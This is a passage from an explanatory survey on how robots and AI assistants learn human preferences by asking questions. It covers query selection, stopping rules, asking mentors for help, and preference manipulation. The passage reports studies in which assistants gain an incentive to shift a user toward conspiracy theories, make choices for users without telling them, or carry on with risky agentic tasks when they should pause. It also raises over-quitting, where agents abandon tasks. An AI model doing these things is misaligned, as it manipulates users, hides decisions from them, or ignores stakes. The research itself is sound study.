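It does need an accurate response model, because the robot has to predict which questions she will find easy. In the usual model, a question gets easier as the gap in reward grows, which favours extreme options. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also struggle when two options are too different to compare. In their model, a person judges an option less precisely the further it is from what she wants. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the squared distances of options A and B from her ideal,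 then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{D_B - D_A}{\sigma_0\sqrt{D_A^2 + D_B^2}}$$

The usual model would set $z$ to a constant times $D_B - D_A$. The table assumes that her ideal speed is 4 metres per second, $\sigma_0 = 0.5$ and the constant is 1.

| Options | Picks the better one, usual model | Picks the better one, new model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 60% | 63% |
| 4 or 6 | 98% | 88% |
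| 0 or 10 | Almost 100% | 73% |

Standing still and racing through the garage are both useless to her, so she might plausibly find that choice odd and answer carelessly. Under this model, the best question offers two options a moderate distance apart, one on each side of the robot's current estimate.

### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in the four simulated tasks described earlier, using 100 random reward functions. Information gain learned faster in all four, with or without an "about equal" option. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on. But they gave only slightly fewer than they did to random questions, so much of this advantage over volume removal came from avoiding the near-ties that volume removal tends to select.

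The researchers then asked 15 people about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people about a real Fetch robot, which has wheels and an arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced each question.

People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, although this difference was statistically significant only for the car and the tossing robot. In those two tasks, participants then watched one behaviour based on each learned reward function and significantly preferred the one based on the information-gain questions. The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch robot because it required too much computing.

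Participants ranked each task's features beforehand to make their answers more consistent. An owner who has never thought about how a robot should carry jars might find even the easier questions hard.

### When to stop asking

Even easy questions take time. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, which can include the time an answer takes or how hard the question is to interpret, and subtract it from the information gain. The robot stops asking when the result is negative for even the best remaining question.

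The robot provably doesn't need to look beyond the next question. The answers to several questions partly overlap, so together they provide no more information than the sum of what each provides alone. If no single question provides enough information to be worth asking, no set of questions does either. This isn't true of the value of information, because two answers that are worthless separately can be valuable together.

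However, the proof assumes that the robot fixes its questions in advance, and a robot that chooses each question after hearing the last answer can sometimes do better. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that the owner wants her tools back in their old places, and spreads the other 1 percent evenly over 1,024 new layouts. Each question carries a penalty of 0.1 bits. Asking "The same places as before?" gains only 0.08 bits on average, so a robot following the rule would stop. But if she says no, ten more questions can each gain a full bit, for a net gain of 9 bits. A 1 percent chance of gaining 9 bits is worth 0.09 bits, which outweighs the 0.02 bits lost on the first question and makes it worth asking.

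In simulations with 100 users, the stopping rule ended the questions close to the best moment. But the researchers had first tuned the penalty for asking a question on 100 other simulated users, which a robot with one owner can't do.

It is also hard to say how many bits a minute of her time is worth. *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes choosing the question that gains the most information per unit of time, so nobody has to convert seconds into bits. The two rules can pick different questions. Suppose one question gains 0.9 bits and takes 10 seconds, while another gains 0.5 bits and takes 4. If a second counts as 0.05 bits, the longer question scores higher by subtraction (0.4 bits to 0.3), but the shorter one scores higher by ratio (0.125 bits per second to 0.09). The ratio is never negative, so the robot can't use it to decide when to stop asking.

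### Why hard decisions can reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell, who used the quarantine example to show that decisions made under uncertainty can reveal preferences, seem to recommend hard questions rather than easy ones. They prove that an observer needs such decisions to identify preferences exactly, and work out how many are enough.

Their setting is a series of yes/no decisions, such as whether a doctor treats a patient for a heart attack. The doctor treats everyone whose chance of a heart attack is above some threshold $c$, which depends on how bad it is to treat a healthy patient and how bad it is to miss a sick one. The observer knows each patient's chance and sees what the doctor does. To find $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to watch

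$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 369 decisions locate the threshold to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 3,690. If there are none, no number is enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do much better.

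The two results are consistent because a decision can be hard in two ways. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor is unsure of the facts but always applies the threshold correctly, even when a patient is barely above it. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, people know the facts but choose almost at random when two options are nearly equal.

A robot can combine the two. In the garage, the owner's threshold for throwing out a box depends on how much she would mind losing something valuable. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether she would lose 20 points or 60 in that case, and considers both equally likely. Throwing out rubbish still gains her 10. She follows the usual response model with $\beta = 0.5$. The robot asks what she would do with a box that has a given chance of being rubbish.

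| Possible losses | Chance the box is rubbish | Says "throw it out" if the loss is smaller | Says "throw it out" if the loss is larger | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 60 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 0 bits |
| 20 or 60 | 80% | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| 55 or 65 | 86% | 61% | 44% | 0.02 bits |

Asking about the 80 percent box works well because the facts are uncertain but her preference is fairly clear either way. Once the robot has narrowed the loss to 55 or 65, every useful question is close to a tie for her. Laidlaw and Russell's ideal decision maker would settle the matter with one answer about the 86 percent box, but a real owner would have to give about fifty independent answers before the robot could be 95 percent sure.

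So the robot should start with questions that are easy for her and move on to harder ones only if it needs a more precise answer. It probably doesn't here, because the difference between 55 and 65 only matters for boxes that are between 85 and 87 percent likely to be rubbish.

Laidlaw and Russell's observer also watches real decisions instead of asking questions. They suggest this can be more accurate, because people find it hard to judge cases in the abstract. For example, the owner may say she would risk losing an old photo album, then hesitate when she is holding the box.

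### When the person's preferences move

A robot that chooses each question based on earlier answers can go wrong if those answers no longer hold. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this with simulated people who chose which of two cases should take priority, as when two patients need the same kidney. They compared two methods of selecting questions against random selection, with up to 50 questions per run.

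Mistakes between nearly equal options did little harm. The better method, which chose questions by information gain, still outperformed random questions when such mistakes were common. It lost most of its advantage when a person's priorities varied more than slightly from one question to the next. The owner with her father's suits may vary in this way, thinking mainly of the space at one moment and of her father at the next.

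When simulated people switched permanently to entirely new preferences, the information-gain method overtook random questions again within 20 comparisons if each case had five features. With ten features, it did no better than random questions after the switch, and sometimes did worse. Its advantage also shrank when the person reasoned in a way the model couldn't represent or used information the system didn't have.

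People sometimes change their answers to the same question. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who compared hypothetical kidney patients in at least three sessions. Six pairs came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when each patient had some advantages over the other, and when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

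Laidlaw and Russell's method relies on these hard cases, so real thresholds are probably blurrier than their theorem assumes. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. A robot could repeat an important question on another day to check whether the answer is stable. If the answer changes, the robot shouldn't just average the two, because the owner may have thought it over and changed her mind.

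Random selection also compares well with careful selection in language-model training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests whether carefully selecting answer pairs gives consistent gains over random selection with the same budget. It notes that simple methods can be surprisingly competitive when a model already writes good answers.

### Changing the form of a question

If the owner can't answer a question, the robot can often ask about the same thing in a different way. It can ask her to compare speeds of 3 and 7 metres per second instead of 4.9 and 5.1. When asking about the bottle of paint thinner, it can turn the label towards the camera so that she doesn't have to guess what is inside.

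The robot can also vary fewer things at once. If two clips differ in speed, route and height, the person has to weigh all three. Bıyık and colleagues tested a way of choosing questions that favours those in which one feature differs much more than the others. Such questions are probably easier to understand, but the robot learns little about trade-offs from the answers. It may learn that she prefers slow to fast and a wide berth around the car to a narrow one, but not which matters more to her when it has to choose.

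### Asking about what a teacher neglected

A robot has to identify what information it is missing before it can ask a clear question. People often teach robots by demonstration, and they have difficulty paying attention to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright every time but pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the distance from the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

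Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use this variation to choose a question:

1. The robot measures how much each feature, such as the distance to the laptop, varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the teacher either did or didn't pay attention to that feature. A language model has already removed features that are irrelevant to the task.
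3. It names the features that the teacher probably neglected, for example by saying that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop.
4. The person gives new demonstrations with those features in mind. The robot relies mainly on these for the named features and on the earlier ones for everything else.

In simulation, this worked better than asking about random features. The researchers then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand. Depending on the condition, the robot asked for more demonstrations without saying why, showed what it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward function improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot didn't say why it was asking, and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned.

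Most of this improvement depended on step 4. When the robot named the feature but gave all demonstrations equal weight, the result got worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But only a robot that has named a feature has good reason to assume that the person paid attention to it. People who had watched the robot's attempt often misjudged which feature it was missing.

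Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce participants' workload, and they didn't clearly prefer it. Five liked it best, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. The researchers had told all participants that all four features mattered, so the study didn't test whether the robot can recognise someone who doesn't care about the laptop.

### Comparisons with an explanation

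Asking for new demonstrations gives more work to someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the task. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks the person to compare clips instead. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the features the person handled consistently, and discards what they seemed to show about the features the person neglected. It also assumes that irrelevant features have almost no effect on the reward. Its remaining uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so when it selects clips by information gain, it automatically picks ones that differ in those features.

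The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it. It then treats her answer as information about that feature alone.

In simulation, correcting the robot's starting belief this way improved the result over standard information gain by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8 percent, after four questions in a task where the teacher had neglected two features. These figures don't include the effect of explanations.

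Twelve people then answered questions with and without the corrected belief, and with and without explanations. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked especially well together. With explanations, people found the questions easier to answer, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. But they didn't feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they showed no significant overall preference for explanations. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so a robot that had to identify it might do worse.

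Questions that focus on one feature can teach the robot about it without showing how to balance it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, explained questions therefore helped at first, but the result got worse as the robot asked more of them. One participant likewise wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The robot should probably start with one feature and then ask the person to weigh several, but Merker and colleagues leave the question of when to switch to future work.

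### Choosing a format

Other kinds of feedback are sometimes easier to give than a comparison of clips. The owner may not know which of two routes through the garage is better, but still be able to stop the robot when it gets too close to her car. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) has the robot choose both which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to ask for, such as approval, corrections, rankings or demonstrations.

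To choose the situations, the robot groups similar ones together and asks more about groups in which earlier feedback contradicted its expectations. It then picks the format $f$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the chance that the person will reply in format $f$, $C(f)$ is the effort it takes, $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n_f$ is how often the person has used the format. The square root makes the robot more likely to try rarely used formats, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The researchers call $V_f$ information gain, but they calculate it as the mismatch that remains between the person's feedback and what the robot has learned from it. The formula divides by $V_f$ because a smaller value is better.

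In four simulated tasks, this method avoided harmful side effects as well as or better than the alternatives. The best order of formats depended on the task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when a robot had to push a box, but after them when it had to avoid breaking vases.

The simulated people always gave accurate feedback when they replied. The chance of a reply depended on the question's format but not its content, so the robot couldn't learn that the owner can rank two shelves but not two unlabelled bottles. As described earlier, when the robot asked for a ranking and both actions were safe, the simulated person picked one at random and the robot recorded the other as unacceptable.

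### What the teacher thinks the robot knows

People can also give unhelpful answers because they misjudge what the robot has already understood. Suppose the owner wants to throw out everything rusty and shows the robot one rusty tool after another. She thinks the rule is obvious, but the robot can't tell whether she means rusty things or metal things. If the robot tells her this, she can show it a shiny spanner she wants to keep.

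In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that tracks what its teacher believes the learner knows. People taught it a rule for sorting cards into two bins by colour, fill, number or shape. When the teacher's choices suggested a false impression, the learner corrected it, for example by explaining that the rule might concern shape but could still concern fill.

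The researchers analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught this learner and two others that could only describe their own uncertainty. After a correction, teachers chose more informative cards than after two statements from either of the other learners. They also rated the feedback more useful. But they were no more confident that the learner had understood them, and many found the three learners equally easy to teach or couldn't tell them apart.

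## When the person does not have the answer

The owner can't say what is in a box she has forgotten, however well the robot words its question. She also can't say which workbench layout suits her best if she has only ever used one. In such cases, the robot has five other options. The last is a fallback action, which a system takes when it can neither act with confidence nor get an answer.

| Move | When it fits | In the garage |
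|---|---|---|
| Help her find out | She has no settled preference, and trying things does little harm | Set up another workbench layout |
| Consult another source | The answer is a fact available elsewhere | Open the box or ring her brother |
| Take a reversible step | A mistake will show while the robot can still undo it | Lend her father's suits to her brother for three months |
| Wait | The answer is on its way and delay does little harm | Leave a locked trunk until the key arrives |
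| Use a fallback action | Nobody can answer | Keep the box dry and shut |

Reversible steps and waiting only postpone the decision, so they help only if something useful happens in the meantime. While the suits are away, the owner may find that she misses them or that she is glad of the space. Moving the forgotten box to the shed wouldn't teach her anything, since she wouldn't miss it.

### Finding out by trying

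*Beyond expert users* found that examples often helped people state a preference about a sweater. Some preferences take longer to form, because the person has to live with each option for a while. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models this process. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem, named after slot machines, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards she doesn't know. She has to divide her time between trying options and repeating the best one so far. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

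1. The person asks for an option.
2. The robot picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person finds out how much she likes it, but the robot doesn't.

Suppose the owner asks for a workbench layout every morning, the robot sets one up, and she has a good or a bad day at the bench. The robot sees her requests but not how her days go. It can still help her if she asks for the layout with the best record so far more often than any other. On a few scheduled days, spaced further and further apart, the robot sets up each layout in turn, whatever she asks for. On all other days, it sets up the layout she has requested most often. The scheduled days keep improving her estimates, so the best layout eventually becomes her most frequent request. The share of days she spends on worse layouts then falls towards zero, a property called consistency. Consistency only describes the long run,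 so she may have many bad days first.

In another version, the robot moves first and either picks an option itself or lets the person pick. It learns about her tastes only when she picks. The researchers trained robots for this in simulation, and a clear pattern emerged:

1. **Explore.** The robot tries all the options evenly, so that the person gets to know them.
2. **Observe.** It lets her choose and watches what she picks.
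3. **Exploit.** It repeats the option she seems to like best.

A robot trained to help someone who already knew her preferences skipped the first phase.

### Mistaking a learner for an expert

Skipping that phase can lock in a bad option. Say the owner's old layout gives her a good day 50 percent of the time, and a new layout would do so 80 percent of the time. She tries the new layout once and has a bad day, a 20 percent chance. It now has no good days in one try, so she goes back to the old layout.

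A robot that assumes she knows what she likes sets up whichever layout she has requested most, which is soon the old one. If she asks for the new layout on a whim a week later, the robot treats the request as a slip and sets up the old one. She never gets the second try that would probably have changed her mind, and she loses 30 good days in every 100. The usual response model doesn't allow for this because it treats a person's mistakes as independent, so that they average out, whereas a learner's early mistake affects what she tries next.

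The researchers measured the damage with simulated people who chose between four options over 50 rounds. Each round was worth one point if it went well and nothing otherwise. The table shows how many points a robot added or lost compared with leaving the person alone.

| How the person learns | Robot models her learning | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, or a random one 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
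| Stays after a good round, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could turn out very good (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal rule (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The last person had little to gain from help, and the robot's training was only approximate, so it made her slightly worse off.

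### Why a clear learner is easier to help

The person who gained most follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. After a good day she asks for the same layout again, and after a bad day she asks for one of the others at random. This is a poor way to learn. If three layouts gave good days 80, 50 and 50 percent of the time, she would use the best one only 56 percent of the time in the long run. But the robot can work out from each request exactly how the previous day went.

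| Day | She asks for | Robot sets up | Her day | What her next request reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Good | She asks for A again, so A went well |
| 2 | A | B | Bad | She asks for something other than B, so B went badly |
| 3 | C | C | Bad | She asks for something other than C, so C went badly |
| 4 | B | A | Good | She asks for A, so A went well |

After four days the robot knows that both of A's days were good, while B and C have each had one bad day. Her request for B on day 4 means only that C went badly, not that she likes B, which she had disliked two days earlier. Since the robot now has the same information as someone who experiences the results directly, it can use the best known strategy for choosing between the layouts. In the simulations, this person and her robot fell 3.5 points short of always using the best option, compared with 3.2 points for the best learner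 without a robot.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* also proves a limit on what any robot can do. If it is to pick the wrong one of $N$ options with a probability of at most $f$, her choices must give it at least

$$(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best. For 16 options and an error rate of 10 percent, that is 2.6 bits. A skilled learner whose choices are hard to interpret may not provide this much. Across twelve simulated strategies, people whose early choices revealed more about the best option did better with a robot's help (a correlation of −0.82 between information and shortfall).

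Outside the model, the owner doesn't have to convey this information through her requests. The robot can ask her every evening whether the day went well, and she can answer even if she doesn't know which layout is best. When a person is unsure about a preference, the robot should often ask about an experience instead.

All these people were simulated, and nobody knows which strategy a given owner uses. Assuming that she mostly picks the best option so far was fairly safe, since it helped all four of the weaker learners. The model also assumes that a bad choice spoils only one round. That is true of workbenches, but the owner can't undo throwing away her father's suits.

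### Ask the user, look it up or think harder

When the robot is missing a fact, it has to notice the gap and then find a better source. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this. Its benchmark has 650 tasks that a model can't complete as given because a document is missing, the request is ambiguous, or the problem is too hard for the model to solve without more reasoning. The model has to choose between searching for documents, asking the user and reasoning step by step.

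The best of six models chose correctly 55 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49 percent of the time. Always asking the user would have been correct 38 percent of the time. The models too often treated the request as unclear when the problem lay elsewhere. For example, a model that is asked for the best yoga class in New York and given a document about London may ask whether the user means London, even though the request is clear and the document is wrong. GPT-4o recognised 76 percent of the ambiguous requests, but only 19 percent of the missing documents and 20 percent of the problems that were too hard for it. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

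The researchers got better results by having the model write down the question it wanted to ask before deciding whom to ask:

- If the question only rephrases the request, the model hasn't understood the problem and should reason further.
- If the question has one factual answer, the model should search for it.
- If several answers would be reasonable, only the user can choose between them.

To tell the last two apart, they gave the model a made-up answer and asked it for a different one. A model given "New York" as the answer to "Which city do you mean?" can easily suggest London. When the question is about a fact the model doesn't know, it tends to repeat the made-up answer. With this test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 49 to 61 percent, and the other five models also improved.

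Under this test, the robot in the garage would look inside the forgotten box itself but ask the owner about her father's suits. However, the benchmark's simulated user, played by GPT-4o, always had the clarification the model needed. A robot that is right to ask its owner can still hear "I'm not sure", and none of the three choices covers that answer.

### When help is not available

A system that can't get an answer needs to recognise which of its actions are safe. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) studied whether an agent can learn this without a designer labelling any action as safe. The agent sees handwritten digits and names them. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. An eleventh action, called asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing, for which no digit is right.

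An ordinary agent, with one neural network to predict rewards, asked for help with fewer than 2 percent of the clothing pictures. It guessed on the rest because the network usually predicted a good reward for at least one of the ten digits. The cautious agent used 2,000 networks, each trained from a different random start. Their predictions were similar for digits and for the reward for asking for help, but varied for a picture of a boot. The agent repeatedly drew 20 networks and improved its choices according to the one that predicted the lowest reward. When it considered one picture at a time, it asked for help with 89 percent of the clothing and 2 percent of the digits. When it had to find a single policy for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help with 29 percent.

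In a harder task, a mark on the picture shows whether help is available. Asking for help earns 0.05 points if it is available and loses 1.22 if it isn't. Naming the digit $a$ earns $a + 1$ points if it is right and loses $(a+2)/9$ if it is wrong. A blind guess therefore loses 0.1 points on average whichever digit the agent names, but a wrong "0" loses only 0.22 points, while a wrong "9" loses 1.22. When shown clothing, the cautious agents often asked for help if it was available. If it wasn't, they never asked and named lower digits instead, a fallback that nobody had pointed out to them.

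The safest action isn't always to stop. In a small driving simulation, cautious and ordinary agents trained on roads with obstacles only in the ditches. When obstacles later appeared on the road itself, the cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer of them, while the ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed.

Agents need experience to learn this kind of caution. With only 1 percent of the training pictures, the agents hadn't learned that asking for help reliably brought a reward, and more pessimism didn't make them ask more. The reward for help was also fixed, no matter how much the helper knew. An agent trained this way would keep asking an owner who has forgotten everything, because it would treat that as safe.

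Language-model agents can be told to quit a task when they are unsure. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with incomplete instructions, using simulated tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. Another model scored the results from 0 to 3. Telling the agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22.

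Quitting reduced helpfulness only slightly, partly because most of these agents weren't very helpful to begin with. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1.05 for helpfulness without the option to quit. Every task was also designed to go wrong, so the results don't show how many harmless tasks the same instruction would make an agent abandon.

### A mentor for mistakes that can't be undone

Most learning algorithms try everything and recover from their mistakes. That fails when one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster, and the agent can't tell which is which. It then needs either prior knowledge or somebody to ask.

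*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes when asking is enough. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Its goal is to keep the total chance of a catastrophe close to the mentor's, which is a strict standard because small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

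Their first result is negative. If the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. If the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn, the following method works:

1. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, based on earlier answers.
2. It looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action.
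3. If even that one is too different, it asks and does what the mentor would do.
4. Otherwise it follows its own prediction. It also asks at random now and then, to keep its predictions accurate.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward as well. Over a long enough time, the agent does almost as well as the mentor on average and hardly ever needs to ask. "Long enough" can be very long, though. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, then over $T$ steps both the average shortfall and the share of steps with a question shrink roughly like

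$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 3 percent after a million steps for $n = 1$, but 53 percent for $n = 10$. Describing a garage takes far more than ten numbers. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The guarantee also requires that similar situations call for similar actions, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Unmarked boxes break this requirement. If the mentor has the robot throw out a box of newspapers, a box of letters that looks the same will seem familiar, so the robot may throw out the letters without asking.

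The agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor, who doesn't have to be the best possible decision maker. If the owner would throw out the letters because she has forgotten them, the robot may throw them out too. She must also always be there and always name an action, so she can't answer "I'm not sure." But "Don't throw it out until somebody has looked" counts as an action, and an owner who says that is a safe mentor even if she doesn't know what is in the box. A robot that needs this kind of help should ask what would be safe to do, which is often easier to answer than what is true.

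Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system. How an agent could learn cautiously without a mentor remains open. One idea is to learn from mistakes that are bad but not disastrous, as people do after food poisoning.

### Helping people decide without deciding for them

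A robot that helps someone form a preference can also push her towards one. If it sets up layout A more often, or only on days when she has easy work, she may come to prefer A for reasons that have little to do with the layout. Someone with no settled preference is especially easy to influence, because she has nothing to compare the robot's suggestion with.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can have an incentive to change what a person wants without anybody intending it. In the paper's example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate that at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each further conspiracy theory at +100. If the assistant's goal is to maximize the sum of Bob's ratings as they come in, converting him produces a net gain from the third step. Carroll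 and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on long-run engagement pursue roughly this goal.

Judging everything by a person's original wishes doesn't solve the problem. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but an assistant that serves his original ambition would keep him writing poems even though it makes him miserable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an assistant and find a weakness in each.

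| What the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her wishes at each moment | It changes her into someone easier to please |
| Her wishes at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves of it afterwards |
| Her wishes at the start | It holds her to views she would have outgrown |
| The wishes she would have had without the system | It can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
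| Her wishes at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often it can do almost nothing |
| Her wishes about the next step only | It misses later harm, as with clickbait |
| One "correct" version of her wishes | Somebody has to choose the correct version |
| Every set of wishes she might come to have, each at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often it can only do nothing |

The last goal, which the paper itself proposes, allows only influence that is clearly desirable. It rules out converting Bob, because his present self objects. It would allow a lesson that the student is glad of both before and after it changes her. But it gives every version of a person a veto, including versions that only bad influence would produce, so the system can only do nothing when a person's possible selves disagree strongly.

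The robot at the workbench has a similar difficulty, because it can't always tell from its owner's choices alone whether it has informed her or changed her. In the assistive bandit, how much she would enjoy each layout is fixed and trying them only teaches her what it is, whereas in Bob's case the experience changes what he enjoys. The two can look the same from the outside, since in both the person tries something and then asks for more of it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the story attached to it.

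*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, for example by measuring how much her choices change over a given period. For teaching, the standard could be how much a human tutor would change a student's preferences. This limit doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences are right. But it slows the change in an owner's preferences whether she has discovered a much better layout or the robot is manipulating her.

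A simpler safeguard is to tell people when the system has made a choice for them. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that store notes about their users, using questions where the right choice depended on the user's values. With a neutral note, two models never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. After the researchers planted a preference in the notes, the models picked one without explaining it in 80 to 95 percent of answers. A user who once asked for short answers may therefore not notice that the assistant has made a decision for her. The paper proposes that an assistant say so whenever it shortens an answer or picks an option. In the garage, the robot would say that it had chosen layout A today and that B and C were still untested.

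Many people would want at least that much. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents objected to AI that tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. But leaving the owner entirely alone can also hurt her. Tutors and therapy chatbots are useful because they change people, and if the robot never suggests a new layout, she can lose the same 30 good days in 100 as if it had locked in the old one. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to offer her the new layout for a week, tell her why, and then restore the old one unless she asks it not to.

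## What language-model assistants and robots do now

Language-model assistants usually answer or act when they should ask. They can often detect that a request is unclear, but they pick one interpretation and go ahead anyway. Models change quickly, so test results depend on when the test was run and which models it included.

### Noticing ambiguity without mentioning it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, May 2026) reports tests of ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One ambiguous question is who played Annie, where the answer depends on whether the person means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 version. The models were already old when the paper came out. Six were from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and the others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

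Most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions when the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when the researchers simply asked the question, the models nearly always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, in at most about 5 percent of the ambiguous cases.

The models were worse at detecting ambiguity than this gap suggests, because several of them also labeled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that asked for clarification every time it applied that label would be very annoying to use.

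With relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more accurately but asked clarifying questions even less often. A passage about the 1982 film answers one reading of the person's question but doesn't show which film they meant. Su and Cardie suspect that the models rarely ask because training rewards answers that human raters find helpful.

Training models to reason at length doesn't seem to help. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram but the dog's weight isn't given. Two reasoning models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24 percent less on average than similar models without reasoning training. They often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. These models date from early 2025, but in the REVOIR experiments, GPT-5.4-mini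 also hardly asked more when it had more time to think.

### Agents that carry on

An agent with access to someone's bookings can do far more harm than a wrong answer about Annie. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in simulated offices, banks and travel agencies. Their benchmark, released in July 2026, has 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradictory instruction or a broken tool, and the agent should refuse or ask before it does anything important.

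An agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first version and holds back in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0, and one that acts at random averages at most 25 percent.

| Model | Acts when it should | Holds back when it should | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
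| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

GPT-5.5 got 52.5 percent of the pairs right, and GPT-4o, the weakest model, got 33 percent. Newer models weren't reliably better at holding back. Claude and Gemini models improved at this from one generation to the next, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping.

The agents were good at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool, getting 67 percent of pairs right, but bad at noticing that two pieces of evidence conflicted, getting only 28 percent right. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74 percent of the failures came after a tool had already shown the agent the sign.

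More worryingly, the stakes made almost no difference to how often the agents declined or asked. They did so in 63 percent of tasks that would change something, such as sending money, and in 62 percent of tasks that only required a report.

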